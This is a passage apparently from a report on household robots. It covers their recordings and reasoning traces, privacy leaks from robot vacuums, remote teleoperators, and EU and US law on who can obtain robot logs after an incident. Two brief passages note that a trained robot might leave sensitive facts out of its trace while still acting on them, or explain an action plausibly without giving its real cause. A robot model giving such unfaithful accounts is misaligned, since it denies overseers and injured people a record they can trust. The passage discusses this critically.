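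Families who lived with Temi were calmer about it. In the four-day trial, five of the eight said the robot stayed within an agreed area, and four considered it no worse than the devices they already had. Still, parents in two families worried that young children might undress in front of it, and one parent put it into privacy mode during the day because of confidential client information in the home. A boy in another family spent most of his tablet time upstairs, where the robot couldn't go, possibly to escape its reminders.

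These families came from a list of people who had already expressed interest, and four days are too short for a leak or a serious quarrel over the data. Their calm is better evidence about the first week with a robot than about later years. Manufacturers might also do more to keep people informed. In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues investigated how a robot could use all its abilities, including movement, to ease privacy concerns. Turning its head to the wall would be an obvious signal, and about half of the Wisconsin households suggested something similar.

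### Data that escaped from robot vacuums

In autumn 2020, gig workers in Venezuela posted images from robot vacuums to online forums (Guo, 2022, *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet*). iRobot, which makes the Roomba, had collected the images from the homes of testers and employees and shared them with firms that hire people to label objects in images, so that software can learn to recognise them. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reported that the workers shared at least 15 images in groups where they talked about their work. The images included pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet.

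iRobot confirmed that the images came from its robots in 2020. It pointed out that these were test units and that their users had signed special agreements to send recordings back for training, as Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports. In a public post quoted in Scary Mommy's *Big Brother*, chief executive Colin Angle explained that the company needed such data for features like recognising and avoiding objects. The test robots were in homes in North America, Europe and Asia, and none of the images came from ordinary customers, according to Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*.

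Nearly a dozen testers later told MIT Technology Review (2023) that they felt misled. One did not believe he had agreed to let low-paid contractors see everything and everyone the cameras captured. Even a clear agreement would have covered only the person who signed it, not visitors who walked past the robot.

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation hired a security firm to examine a Roomba model, and the firm found no issues. Such a test examines the device and its defences against intruders, so it can't show what contractors will do with images that the company collected as intended.

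The workers in Venezuela described the contents of images in words by hand, and a reasoning model does this automatically. A company with stored traces might need fewer people to look at its images, which would remove one way for images to leak. But anyone who obtained a leaked trace could search it without labeling it first.

A fault in DJI's Romo vacuums, which did not involve labelling, left about 7,000 robots open to outside access, according to *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* (Godwin, 2026). DJI says it fixed the fault in February 2026. The 7,000 are robots that could be accessed, and the number that were accessed may be far lower. Similarly, the 15 Roomba images are only those that journalists obtained, and nobody has published a count of how many others the workers shared.

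One fault can expose thousands of homes because a manufacturer's robots usually run the same software and connect to the same servers. An intruder who gained access to reasoning traces through such a fault could search the traces from all of those homes at once for a phrase such as "she is now alone".

### What a remote operator sees

During a remote session, the 1X expert who controls NEO sees the inside of the home live, including whatever is on the table. *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (Sandoval, 2026) discusses these hidden operators alongside the better-known concerns about surveillance and data collection. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, 1X claims to protect residents with face blurring, voice recognition and restricted areas, but it is unclear who manages the data and how the company records it.

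Face blurring would do little to protect the woman with the tablets, because an operator has to see a carton clearly to pick it up and will often see the label too. No setting can delete what the operator remembers. A restricted area protects more, because neither the model nor the operator can take the robot there.

Storing the headset video for an inquiry would keep a second copy of the same private scene, along with the name of the person who watched it. The woman might also want that name to find out who had been looking around her living room.

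### Safeguards and the evidence each one costs

Most safeguards for the household's privacy remove something an investigator could use. The table shows how each safeguard affects the evidence for the four possible causes in the tablet case: (a) a misread packet, (b) an arm that took the wrong packet, (c) a habit of binning small cartons and (d) a remote operator. It assumes the record is complete except for what the safeguard removes.

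| Safeguard | Causes that the record could no longer distinguish |
|---|---|
| Storage only on the robot | None, or all four if the robot's memory is lost |
| Faces blurred in stored images | None |
| Packets and labels blurred in stored images | (a), (c) and most versions of (b) |
| Object list instead of images | (a) and (c), and (b) if the list is wrong |
| Whole record deleted after an hour | All four |
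| Only the images deleted after an hour | (a), (c) and most versions of (b) |
| Encryption with a split key | None, or all four if one holder is missing or refuses |
| Sealed storage | None if someone reports the incident in time, otherwise all four |

Without usable images, an investigator could still use the joint data to recognise one version of (b), in which the arm missed its target. An investigator with a copy of the model could also stage the scene with new cartons to test whether the robot generally bins full ones. That would be evidence of the robot's habits, which is only indirect evidence of what happened at 18:04.

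Participants in the Wisconsin study considered home storage the most secure option. Godwin mentions Matic, whose vacuums process their data on the robot. A leak from the manufacturer's servers can't include images that never reached them. But the household could lose the only copy to a fire, a theft or a reset. Local storage also gives control over the record to whoever manages the robot at home, possibly the relative who was steering it that evening. If he deleted the session, the woman could tell from the signed hashes on her phone that something was missing, but not what it was.

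Some designs process only part of the data at home. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, a small computer in the home searched each image for people and objects and sent the image to a cloud model only if it seemed relevant. Fewer images leave the house this way, but the filter may select the ones that families most want to keep at home. In the researchers' example, the computer forwards an image because it has found two people in it.

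Blurring faces would not hinder the inquiry, since no face bears on whether a carton was full. It also protects the woman less than it seems to, because the manufacturer knows whose account the robot belongs to and she may live alone. Blurring labels and packets would hide her illness better, but the investigator could no longer see an open flap or identify the empty carton. If the robot blurred the picture before the model received it, the stored image would at least match the model's input and could be used for a replay. The model might then make more mistakes, though, and Zhang and colleagues warn that obscuring data can destroy the context a robot needs to reason well. Blurring the packets also fails to hide her illness if the trace stored with the picture contains the words "packet of heart tablets".

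A robot that keeps an object list would store something like "mug, newspaper, packet (empty)" and discard the image. If the list contained two packets with their positions, and the arm's commanded path led to the full one, that would support (b). A list with one empty packet is much less useful, because the software that may have misread the carton also produced the list, and there is nothing independent to check it against. Object lists also aren't very private, since a reader can infer diabetes from "glucose monitor, insulin pen" alone.

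Short retention limits what anyone can leak or search. Households in the Wisconsin study made proposals ranging from immediate deletion to keeping data for a set period, and some disagreed about whether that period should be months or years. If the whole record were deleted after an hour, the woman would have none of it the next morning, including the entry on who had control. A manufacturer could instead set a different period for each type of data. The start and end times of remote sessions disclose little, and keeping them for a year would preserve the main evidence for or against (d). Images disclose much more and could be deleted after a week, although that would be too early if the missing packet was a spare.

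Encryption can protect the record for as long as it exists. The robot encrypts its data with a public key, and only someone with the matching private key can read it. During set-up, software can split the private key between the owner and a third party, such as a consumer organisation, and then delete the original. Suppose the private key is 1011. The software picks a random number, 0110, as the owner's share. It compares this share with the key digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101 as the organisation's share. Comparing the two shares in the same way recovers the key, 1011. Either share alone fits every possible key equally well, so neither holder can read the data without the other.

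This arrangement fails if the woman loses her share or dies, or if the organisation closes. The owner might also withhold the share needed to unlock the evidence, for example out of fear of a claim if the robot had injured a cleaner. Adding a third holder, perhaps a court, and letting any two of the three reconstruct the key would help in all these cases. Encryption doesn't protect the images while the model or a remote operator is using them, because both need them in readable form.

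Sealed storage keeps the record closed to everyone until an incident has occurred. The woman would have to report her loss the next day, before the recorder overwrote the evening. It is hard to decide who should be able to declare an incident. If only the manufacturer could break the seal, it might refuse. If any resident could, a jealous partner could invent an incident to read the record. An independent body could release only the ten minutes around the event, which would keep most of the household's life sealed and preserve evidence on all four causes. But the investigator would not see the records of other evenings, when the robot may have left a full packet alone, and would have to rely on a replay to separate (a) from (c).

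### Training the model to draw fewer conclusions

Zhang and colleagues propose to change what the robot infers, in addition to what it stores. They want training to find the behaviour with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ · (R_task(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · C_privacy(sₜ, Iₜ, aₜ))

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the robot's action, and Iₜ is what its model has inferred about the people present. R_task rewards progress with the chore. C_privacy is the penalty for making that inference in that situation, and λ is the weight a particular person gives to privacy. γ normally makes later steps count for less.

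The cost depends on the situation because the proposal builds on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its setting. The woman might want the robot to infer that she needs a new prescription and remind her, but not mention it in front of a visitor. The robot would learn such preferences from instructions, corrections such as "That's private", and gestures such as turning it to face the other way.

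The proposal is a research agenda and includes no test results. It could also make the robot harder to audit. If training penalises the model for writing "heart tablets", the model may learn to omit the words while the picture of the packet influences the arm as before. The trace would then disclose less but also be less faithful. A trace that contained only "The packet goes in the bin" would omit the claim that the packet was empty, which is the only written clue in favour of (a).

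What the robot learns about privacy can be sensitive too. To obey "Never look at the documents on my desk", it has to store that there are private documents on the desk. Zhang and colleagues also list removing old inferences as an unsolved problem. Deleting a sentence from a log is simple, but a model that has learned from it may retain what it learned.

### Recording little, or enough to help the injured

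A robot that grasps 200 objects a day makes 73,000 grasps a year, and perhaps one of them will lead to a dispute. The rest of the record describes people's daily lives. Data the robot never stores can't end up in a contractor's chat group or a police file. Recording little also protects guests and carers even if they don't ask, and nobody has to trust a company's promise about who will see the data.

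The person harmed usually has the least information. The manufacturer has the model, the engineers and its own logs, while the woman only knows that her tablets are gone. Without a record, her family might think she had mislaid them or forgotten finishing the packet, or they might suspect the cleaner. A record showing that the robot's gripper closed at 18:04 would clear both women. If it were deleted to protect their privacy, the woman might not be believed and the cleaner could lose her job.

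The conflict is sharper for some kinds of data than for others. An entry showing who had control discloses little and can settle whether (d) is true, so there is a strong case for keeping it for a long time. Images from around each grasp disclose a great deal, but an investigator needs them to tell the other three causes apart. Keeping them sealed for a week or two, and letting the injured person extend that period, seems a reasonable compromise.

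A manufacturer should delete the reasoning trace no later than the images, even though the trace is small enough to store for longer. The trace is the easiest part of the record to search for private facts, and it is much less useful as evidence once the images are gone.

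## Who must keep the record and who may demand it

The law partly determines how long a manufacturer keeps the tablet record and to whom it must show it. In the European Union, product safety law requires some record-keeping, while laws on data, privacy and liability let people obtain data that a company already holds. The United States has no rules specific to household robots and relies mainly on what the parties to a lawsuit can demand. None of these laws mentions a robot's written reasoning, so whether they cover it depends on wording that legislators chose with other data in mind.

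### Six months of logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs only from AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help people recognise when the system presents a risk, monitor it after sale and supervise its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, here the manufacturer, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (FireTail, *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate*, 2026).

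The woman with the tablets is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A care company that put the robot in her flat would be a deployer. If she bought a robot that kept its log only in its own memory, the manufacturer arguably would not control the log, and nobody would have to keep it for the six-month minimum. Many households prefer to store the log at home for privacy, but doing so could remove that requirement.

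Article 12 doesn't clearly cover reasoning traces. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A log of tasks, grasps, errors and stops might satisfy the article without including any of the model's reasoning. A regulator could argue that the log should show when the robot misread a packet, but could hardly demand reasoning text from a model that produces none.

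The Act lists the minimum contents of records only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. The first item is the date and time each use started and ended. The Act doesn't require a similar entry for remote sessions in a home.

### When a household robot counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1), a robot's AI is high-risk if two conditions are met. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must require assessment by an outside body before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed both conditions in July 2026.

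AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or automation does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that tidies a living room serves convenience, but its failure could injure someone because it moves a heavy machine near people.

Whether a robot needs an outside assessment depends partly on its design. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires one for machines in which a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function. If an ordinary program limits the arm's force and stops it when someone comes close, the manufacturer can argue that the robot's neural network performs no safety function and that the robot isn't high-risk.

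The Omnibus also moved the logging rules for machinery out of the AI Act, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 12 and 19, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so a care company that uses such a robot may have no duty of its own to keep the log. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German safety standards body KAN, describes the change as a short-notice amendment that was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the change's practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

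The Machinery Regulation might not apply to a humanoid at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance". The term easily covers a robot vacuum, but it's less clear whether it covers a humanoid that can carry a pan of hot water.

If the humanoid counts as an appliance, it comes under the Radio Equipment Directive. The AI Act's logging articles still apply directly to high-risk products under that directive. But the directive lets manufacturers assess health and safety themselves, and under the Omnibus an outside assessment required only because of radio interference doesn't make a product high-risk. The logging duty would therefore probably not apply to the humanoid, although it could do the same damage as one that counts as machinery.

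Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that are high-risk whatever the product. Emotion recognition is one of them, so a companion robot that infers from its owner's face that they are sad might need to keep logs from 2 December 2027. Models already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Household robots gain abilities through software updates, so the exemption might not last long.

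### Safety decisions, kept for one year

If the robot is machinery, the Machinery Regulation will apply to it from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains two recording duties. First, in machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", the control system must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. The second duty is to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years from each upload.

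The one-year duty comes closer than any other EU rule to requiring a record of reasons, because it concerns how software reached a decision, but it covers only safety decisions. If the robot stopped its arm because it detected a hand, the record should show how it reached that decision. Putting a packet in the bin is probably not a safety function in this sense, even if the packet contains heart tablets, so the manufacturer could comply and keep nothing about the grasp at 18:04. The regulation also doesn't prescribe a form for the record, so a sensor value, a detection score and the resulting stop command might be enough without any text.

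The five-year log would help with a replay only if the model that chose the packet counted as safety software. Section 1.1.9 is slightly broader and requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software. An investigator could at least learn that an update had taken place if the evidence still existed, but the section sets no retention period.

Both logs in Section 1.2.1 serve "exclusively" to show a competent national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the rules. The woman can't demand them under this regulation.

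Section 1.1.6 requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to its operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". A robot could comply by announcing "I'm throwing away the empty packet". The woman could have objected if she had been in the room, but the robot would not have to store the announcement.

### The owner's right to the robot's data

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives the user of a connected product, whether owner or renter, a right to the data that its use generates. Under Article 4, the company that holds the data must give the user what it can readily obtain, free of charge, in the same quality the company has, and with the metadata needed to interpret the data. Article 5 lets the user have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent robot expert. Under Article 3, robots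 placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users direct access to the data where this is relevant and technically feasible.

Gripper positions, force readings and error messages fall under this right if the manufacturer designed the robot so that somebody can retrieve them. Images from the cameras the robot uses to navigate and grasp objects probably do too.

Whether the trace is covered is open to dispute. Recital 15 excludes information that a company infers or derives from the data through additional investment, in particular with complex proprietary algorithms. A manufacturer could claim that this exclusion applies to a sentence from its own neural network. The woman's lawyer could answer that the sentence required no additional investment, because the robot wrote it during an ordinary chore, like its other log entries. The lawyer's reading seems better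 for a trace that the robot writes while it acts, and the manufacturer's for an analysis that the company runs later on its servers.

Under the Data Act, the manufacturer may insist on confidentiality measures for trade secrets. In exceptional cases it may refuse access if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. The Act doesn't oblige a company to store anything, but the seller must tell buyers before the sale what data the product generates and how long it keeps any data it stores. A buyer could therefore learn in advance that the robot overwrites its images within hours.

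### Personal data and the other people in the home

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, gives rights to everyone whose personal data a company processes, whether or not they own the robot. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person. By this standard, "because she has finished the tablets" is personal data about the woman, even though it is false and a machine wrote it. "The empty packet goes in the bin" names nobody, but it probably qualifies too if the company stores it under her account with a time, because it then describes her medicine in her home. The GDPR therefore covers the trace more clearly than the Data Act does.

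Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. They don't have to give a reason, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a patient could demand his records from a dentist he was thinking of suing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse this right for purposes other than data protection, which could make it harder to obtain records before a lawsuit.

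A month is too long to wait if the company deletes images after a week. Under Article 18, the woman can require the company to keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim. She should ask for this on the first morning, when she requests the copy.

If a company employee was controlling the robot remotely, the person requesting its records would want to know who it was. In the *Pankki S* case (2023), a bank customer asked which employees had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why they had done so. He could get their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. A robot manufacturer might have to disclose the time and purpose of a remote session but could at first withhold the operator's name.

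Article 2 exempts people who process data purely for personal or household purposes, so the woman need not answer a visitor's request for images stored on her robot. The manufacturer is not exempt, so a visitor, the cleaner and the daughter can each ask it for their own data, or ask it to delete that data under Article 17, though it may refuse to delete what it needs for a legal claim. When it sends the woman her copy, it has to protect the others' rights, for example by blurring a visitor's face. If the record never leaves the robot and the company can't access it, a visitor may have nobody to ask for their data.

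These rights provide data but no explanation of why the tablets went in the bin. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but only if a deployer based them on a high-risk system listed in Annex III.

### Disclosure in a claim for damages

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would cover any NEO robots that 1X delivers to EU countries from 2027. It treats software as a product and covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. If the woman had missed her dose and fallen ill, she could claim for the illness. To claim for the tablets alone, she would have to argue that throwing them away amounts to destroying them, and few people would sue over the price of one packet.

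Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. This covers stored reasoning traces, because the article doesn't distinguish them from sensor data or event logs. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so the woman wouldn't have to decipher hundreds of pages of codes. The manufacturer can ask for disclosure too, for instance if the only copy of the record is in her robot.

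Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but helps with presumptions. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

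The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

A claimant may therefore win without proving why the robot acted as it did. If the woman shows that the packet was full and that the robot put it in the bin with no one steering, a court might consider a defect likely without deciding whether the model misread the packet, the arm picked up the wrong one or the robot bins every small carton.

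A manufacturer that stores little doesn't automatically lose, because an image it routinely deleted is no longer at its disposal. A missing log counts more heavily against the manufacturer if the law required it. Under the directive's preamble, a product without a legally required means of logging breaks mandatory safety rules. Whether the robot is machinery or an appliance could therefore affect who has to prove what.

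If a remote operator threw the packet away, the robot may not have been defective. The woman would probably have to sue the operator's employer for negligence under national law, and these disclosure rules need not apply to that claim.

### Lawsuits in the United States

The litigator's article on Mondaq finds no coherent American regulatory framework for household humanoids and describes existing rules as designed for robot vacuums and factory arms. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 assigns the data in a car's event recorder to the car's owner or lessee, but no federal law does the same for a household robot.

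An injured person can obtain the record through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers stored data of any kind, including a reasoning trace, and allows a party to inspect and test objects. The request must be proportionate to what is at stake, so a full replay of the model is unlikely in a dispute over one packet. Many such disputes would go to a small claims court, where discovery is usually limited or unavailable.

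A company has to preserve relevant data once it should expect a lawsuit, so the woman's first step would be a letter demanding this. Under Rule 37(e), a federal court can tell the jury to assume that lost data were unfavourable to the company only if the company intended to deprive her of them. Ordinary overwriting before the letter arrived would not justify that instruction.

The litigator expects the first serious injury case to resemble early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with intense disputes over proprietary data. Discovery can also lead to further claims. In the article's example, a robot cuts a child's face, and the family's lawyers find that the robot had been recording video in the child's bedroom and sending maps of the home to the manufacturer.

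Privacy law gives people in some states another way to request stored information. Californians can ask many large companies what personal information they hold, including inferences used to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this covers inferences a company generates itself. A stored conclusion that the woman skips doses could qualify if the company used it to profile her, but a sentence about an empty packet probably wouldn't.

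### Police requests

In November 2015, a man died in a hot tub at the home of James Bates in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police seized Bates's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, and obtained a warrant for its recordings on Amazon's servers. Amazon supplied account details but resisted releasing the recordings, arguing that the constitutional protection of free speech required the police to show a stronger need for them. The court never ruled on this argument, because Bates agreed to the release in March 2017. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against him later that year.

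The Echo is designed to send recordings only after it detects its wake word. A household robot may film throughout every chore, so police could obtain much more with a similar warrant. They could also ask specifically for the record of its reasoning.

American companies may hand over data without a warrant in an emergency. Amazon told Senator Edward Markey in July 2022 that its subsidiary Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had done this 11 times that year without the owner's consent. Since 18 August 2026, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543 has allowed authorities in one EU member state to order data directly from certain online service providers in another. Providers normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation could cover a robot manufacturer's cloud service if storing users' data is a defining part of that service.

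Police can get only what exists in readable form. If the manufacturer can't decrypt the record, the police have to turn to the owner or whoever else holds a share of the key.

### Voluntary standards

Harmonised standards, which translate EU safety law into technical requirements, could specify what a robot's log must contain. No such standards were available when Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt designed an audit for robots that clean hospital ventilation systems (*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, 2026). They found existing audit methods insufficient for robots, partly because good results in simulation don't guarantee safety in the real world.

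The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that reached the draft stage in 2025. The draft describes what logging systems should be able to do and how to structure information about events. It applies to AI systems in general, so a committee would still have to decide which events matter for a robot that handles objects in a home.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. Alan Winfield, who proposed the ethical black box, led the group that wrote it. One of the higher levels for users requires a system to explain its most recent action on request, and the next also requires it to say what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The woman's family would want similar explanations, but a robot could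 meet the first requirement with a plausible answer that doesn't reflect the real cause of its action.

RCAN (Robot Communication and Addressing Network), a small open specification for messages to and from robots, deals with reasoning most directly. Its *AI Accountability* proposes a "Thought log" that other software can query. Each entry contains the time, the model, the instruction, a snapshot of the context, the action, a confidence value and the reasoning. The entry for the resulting command can carry the same ID, so an investigator could match the reasoning to the command that followed it. The specification doesn't define what the snapshot must contain, so a snapshot could leave out the camera image.

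Only someone with owner-level rights or higher may read the reasoning. A daughter with an ordinary user account might see that the robot put something in the bin, but not the robot's reasoning about the empty packet.

RCAN also lets owners require their approval for certain types of action. If the owner had required approval for throwing things away, the robot would have had to wait for an answer before it binned the packet, and the log would show who answered.

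RCAN has little standing so far, and no manufacturer of household robots appears to use it. The specification recommends the Thought log but doesn't require it. *AI Decision Accountability at the Protocol Layer* (RCAN Working Group, 2026), a brief for standards committees, presents the log as mandatory, possibly because the brief is based on an earlier version of the specification. The brief describes RCAN as a working draft and invites committees to adopt parts of it. The only implementation it names is OpenCastor, the same project's open-source robot software, which runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

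Some of RCAN's legal claims are also doubtful. It presents a digital watermark on robot commands as a way to comply with Article 50(2) of the AI Act, but that provision concerns synthetic audio, images, video and text. Anyone with a watermark can look up the command without logging in and see what the robot did and when, which is poor privacy protection for a home.

### Who could obtain what about the tablets

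Suppose the woman lives in an EU country, bought the robot in 2027 and reports the loss the next morning. The manufacturer keeps the record on its own server and has not yet deleted anything. The table shows what each party could obtain.

| Part of the record | Owner | Daughter | Court | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of remote sessions | Yes | With her mother's authority | Yes | Yes, if relevant to its inquiry |
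| Gripper and joint data | Yes, under the Data Act | With her mother's authority | Yes | Yes, if relevant to its inquiry |
| Camera images | Probably, with other people's faces blurred | Images of herself, or more with her mother's authority | Yes | Yes, if relevant to its inquiry |
| Reasoning trace | Probably, under the GDPR | With her mother's authority | Yes | Yes, if relevant to its inquiry |
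| Copy of the model for a replay | No | No | Possibly, through an expert bound to secrecy | Possibly, to check safety rules |

If the daughter bought the robot for her mother, the daughter is the user under the Data Act and can ask for the data herself. But Article 4(12) lets the company give the daughter personal data about her mother only if there is a legal basis under the GDPR, such as the mother's consent, and health data need stronger grounds. The mother keeps her own right of access whoever paid for the robot.

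A court can order the most disclosure, but only after somebody has sued and made the claim plausible. The woman can use the data she obtains as owner to make her claim plausible. Joint data showing the gripper closing on something as thick as her carton, together with the packet from the bin, would help considerably. A replay would be harder to obtain because the disclosure rules don't clearly entitle a claimant to run experiments on the model.

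A market surveillance authority checks whether products are safe, and Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 lets it demand technical data and, where necessary, access to embedded software. A data protection authority can obtain the personal data it needs to investigate a complaint. Neither has to work out for the woman what happened that evening or give her the record. One lost packet would probably not prompt a safety investigation, but similar reports from many homes might, and the market surveillance authority could then find out whether the robots tended to throw away small cartons.
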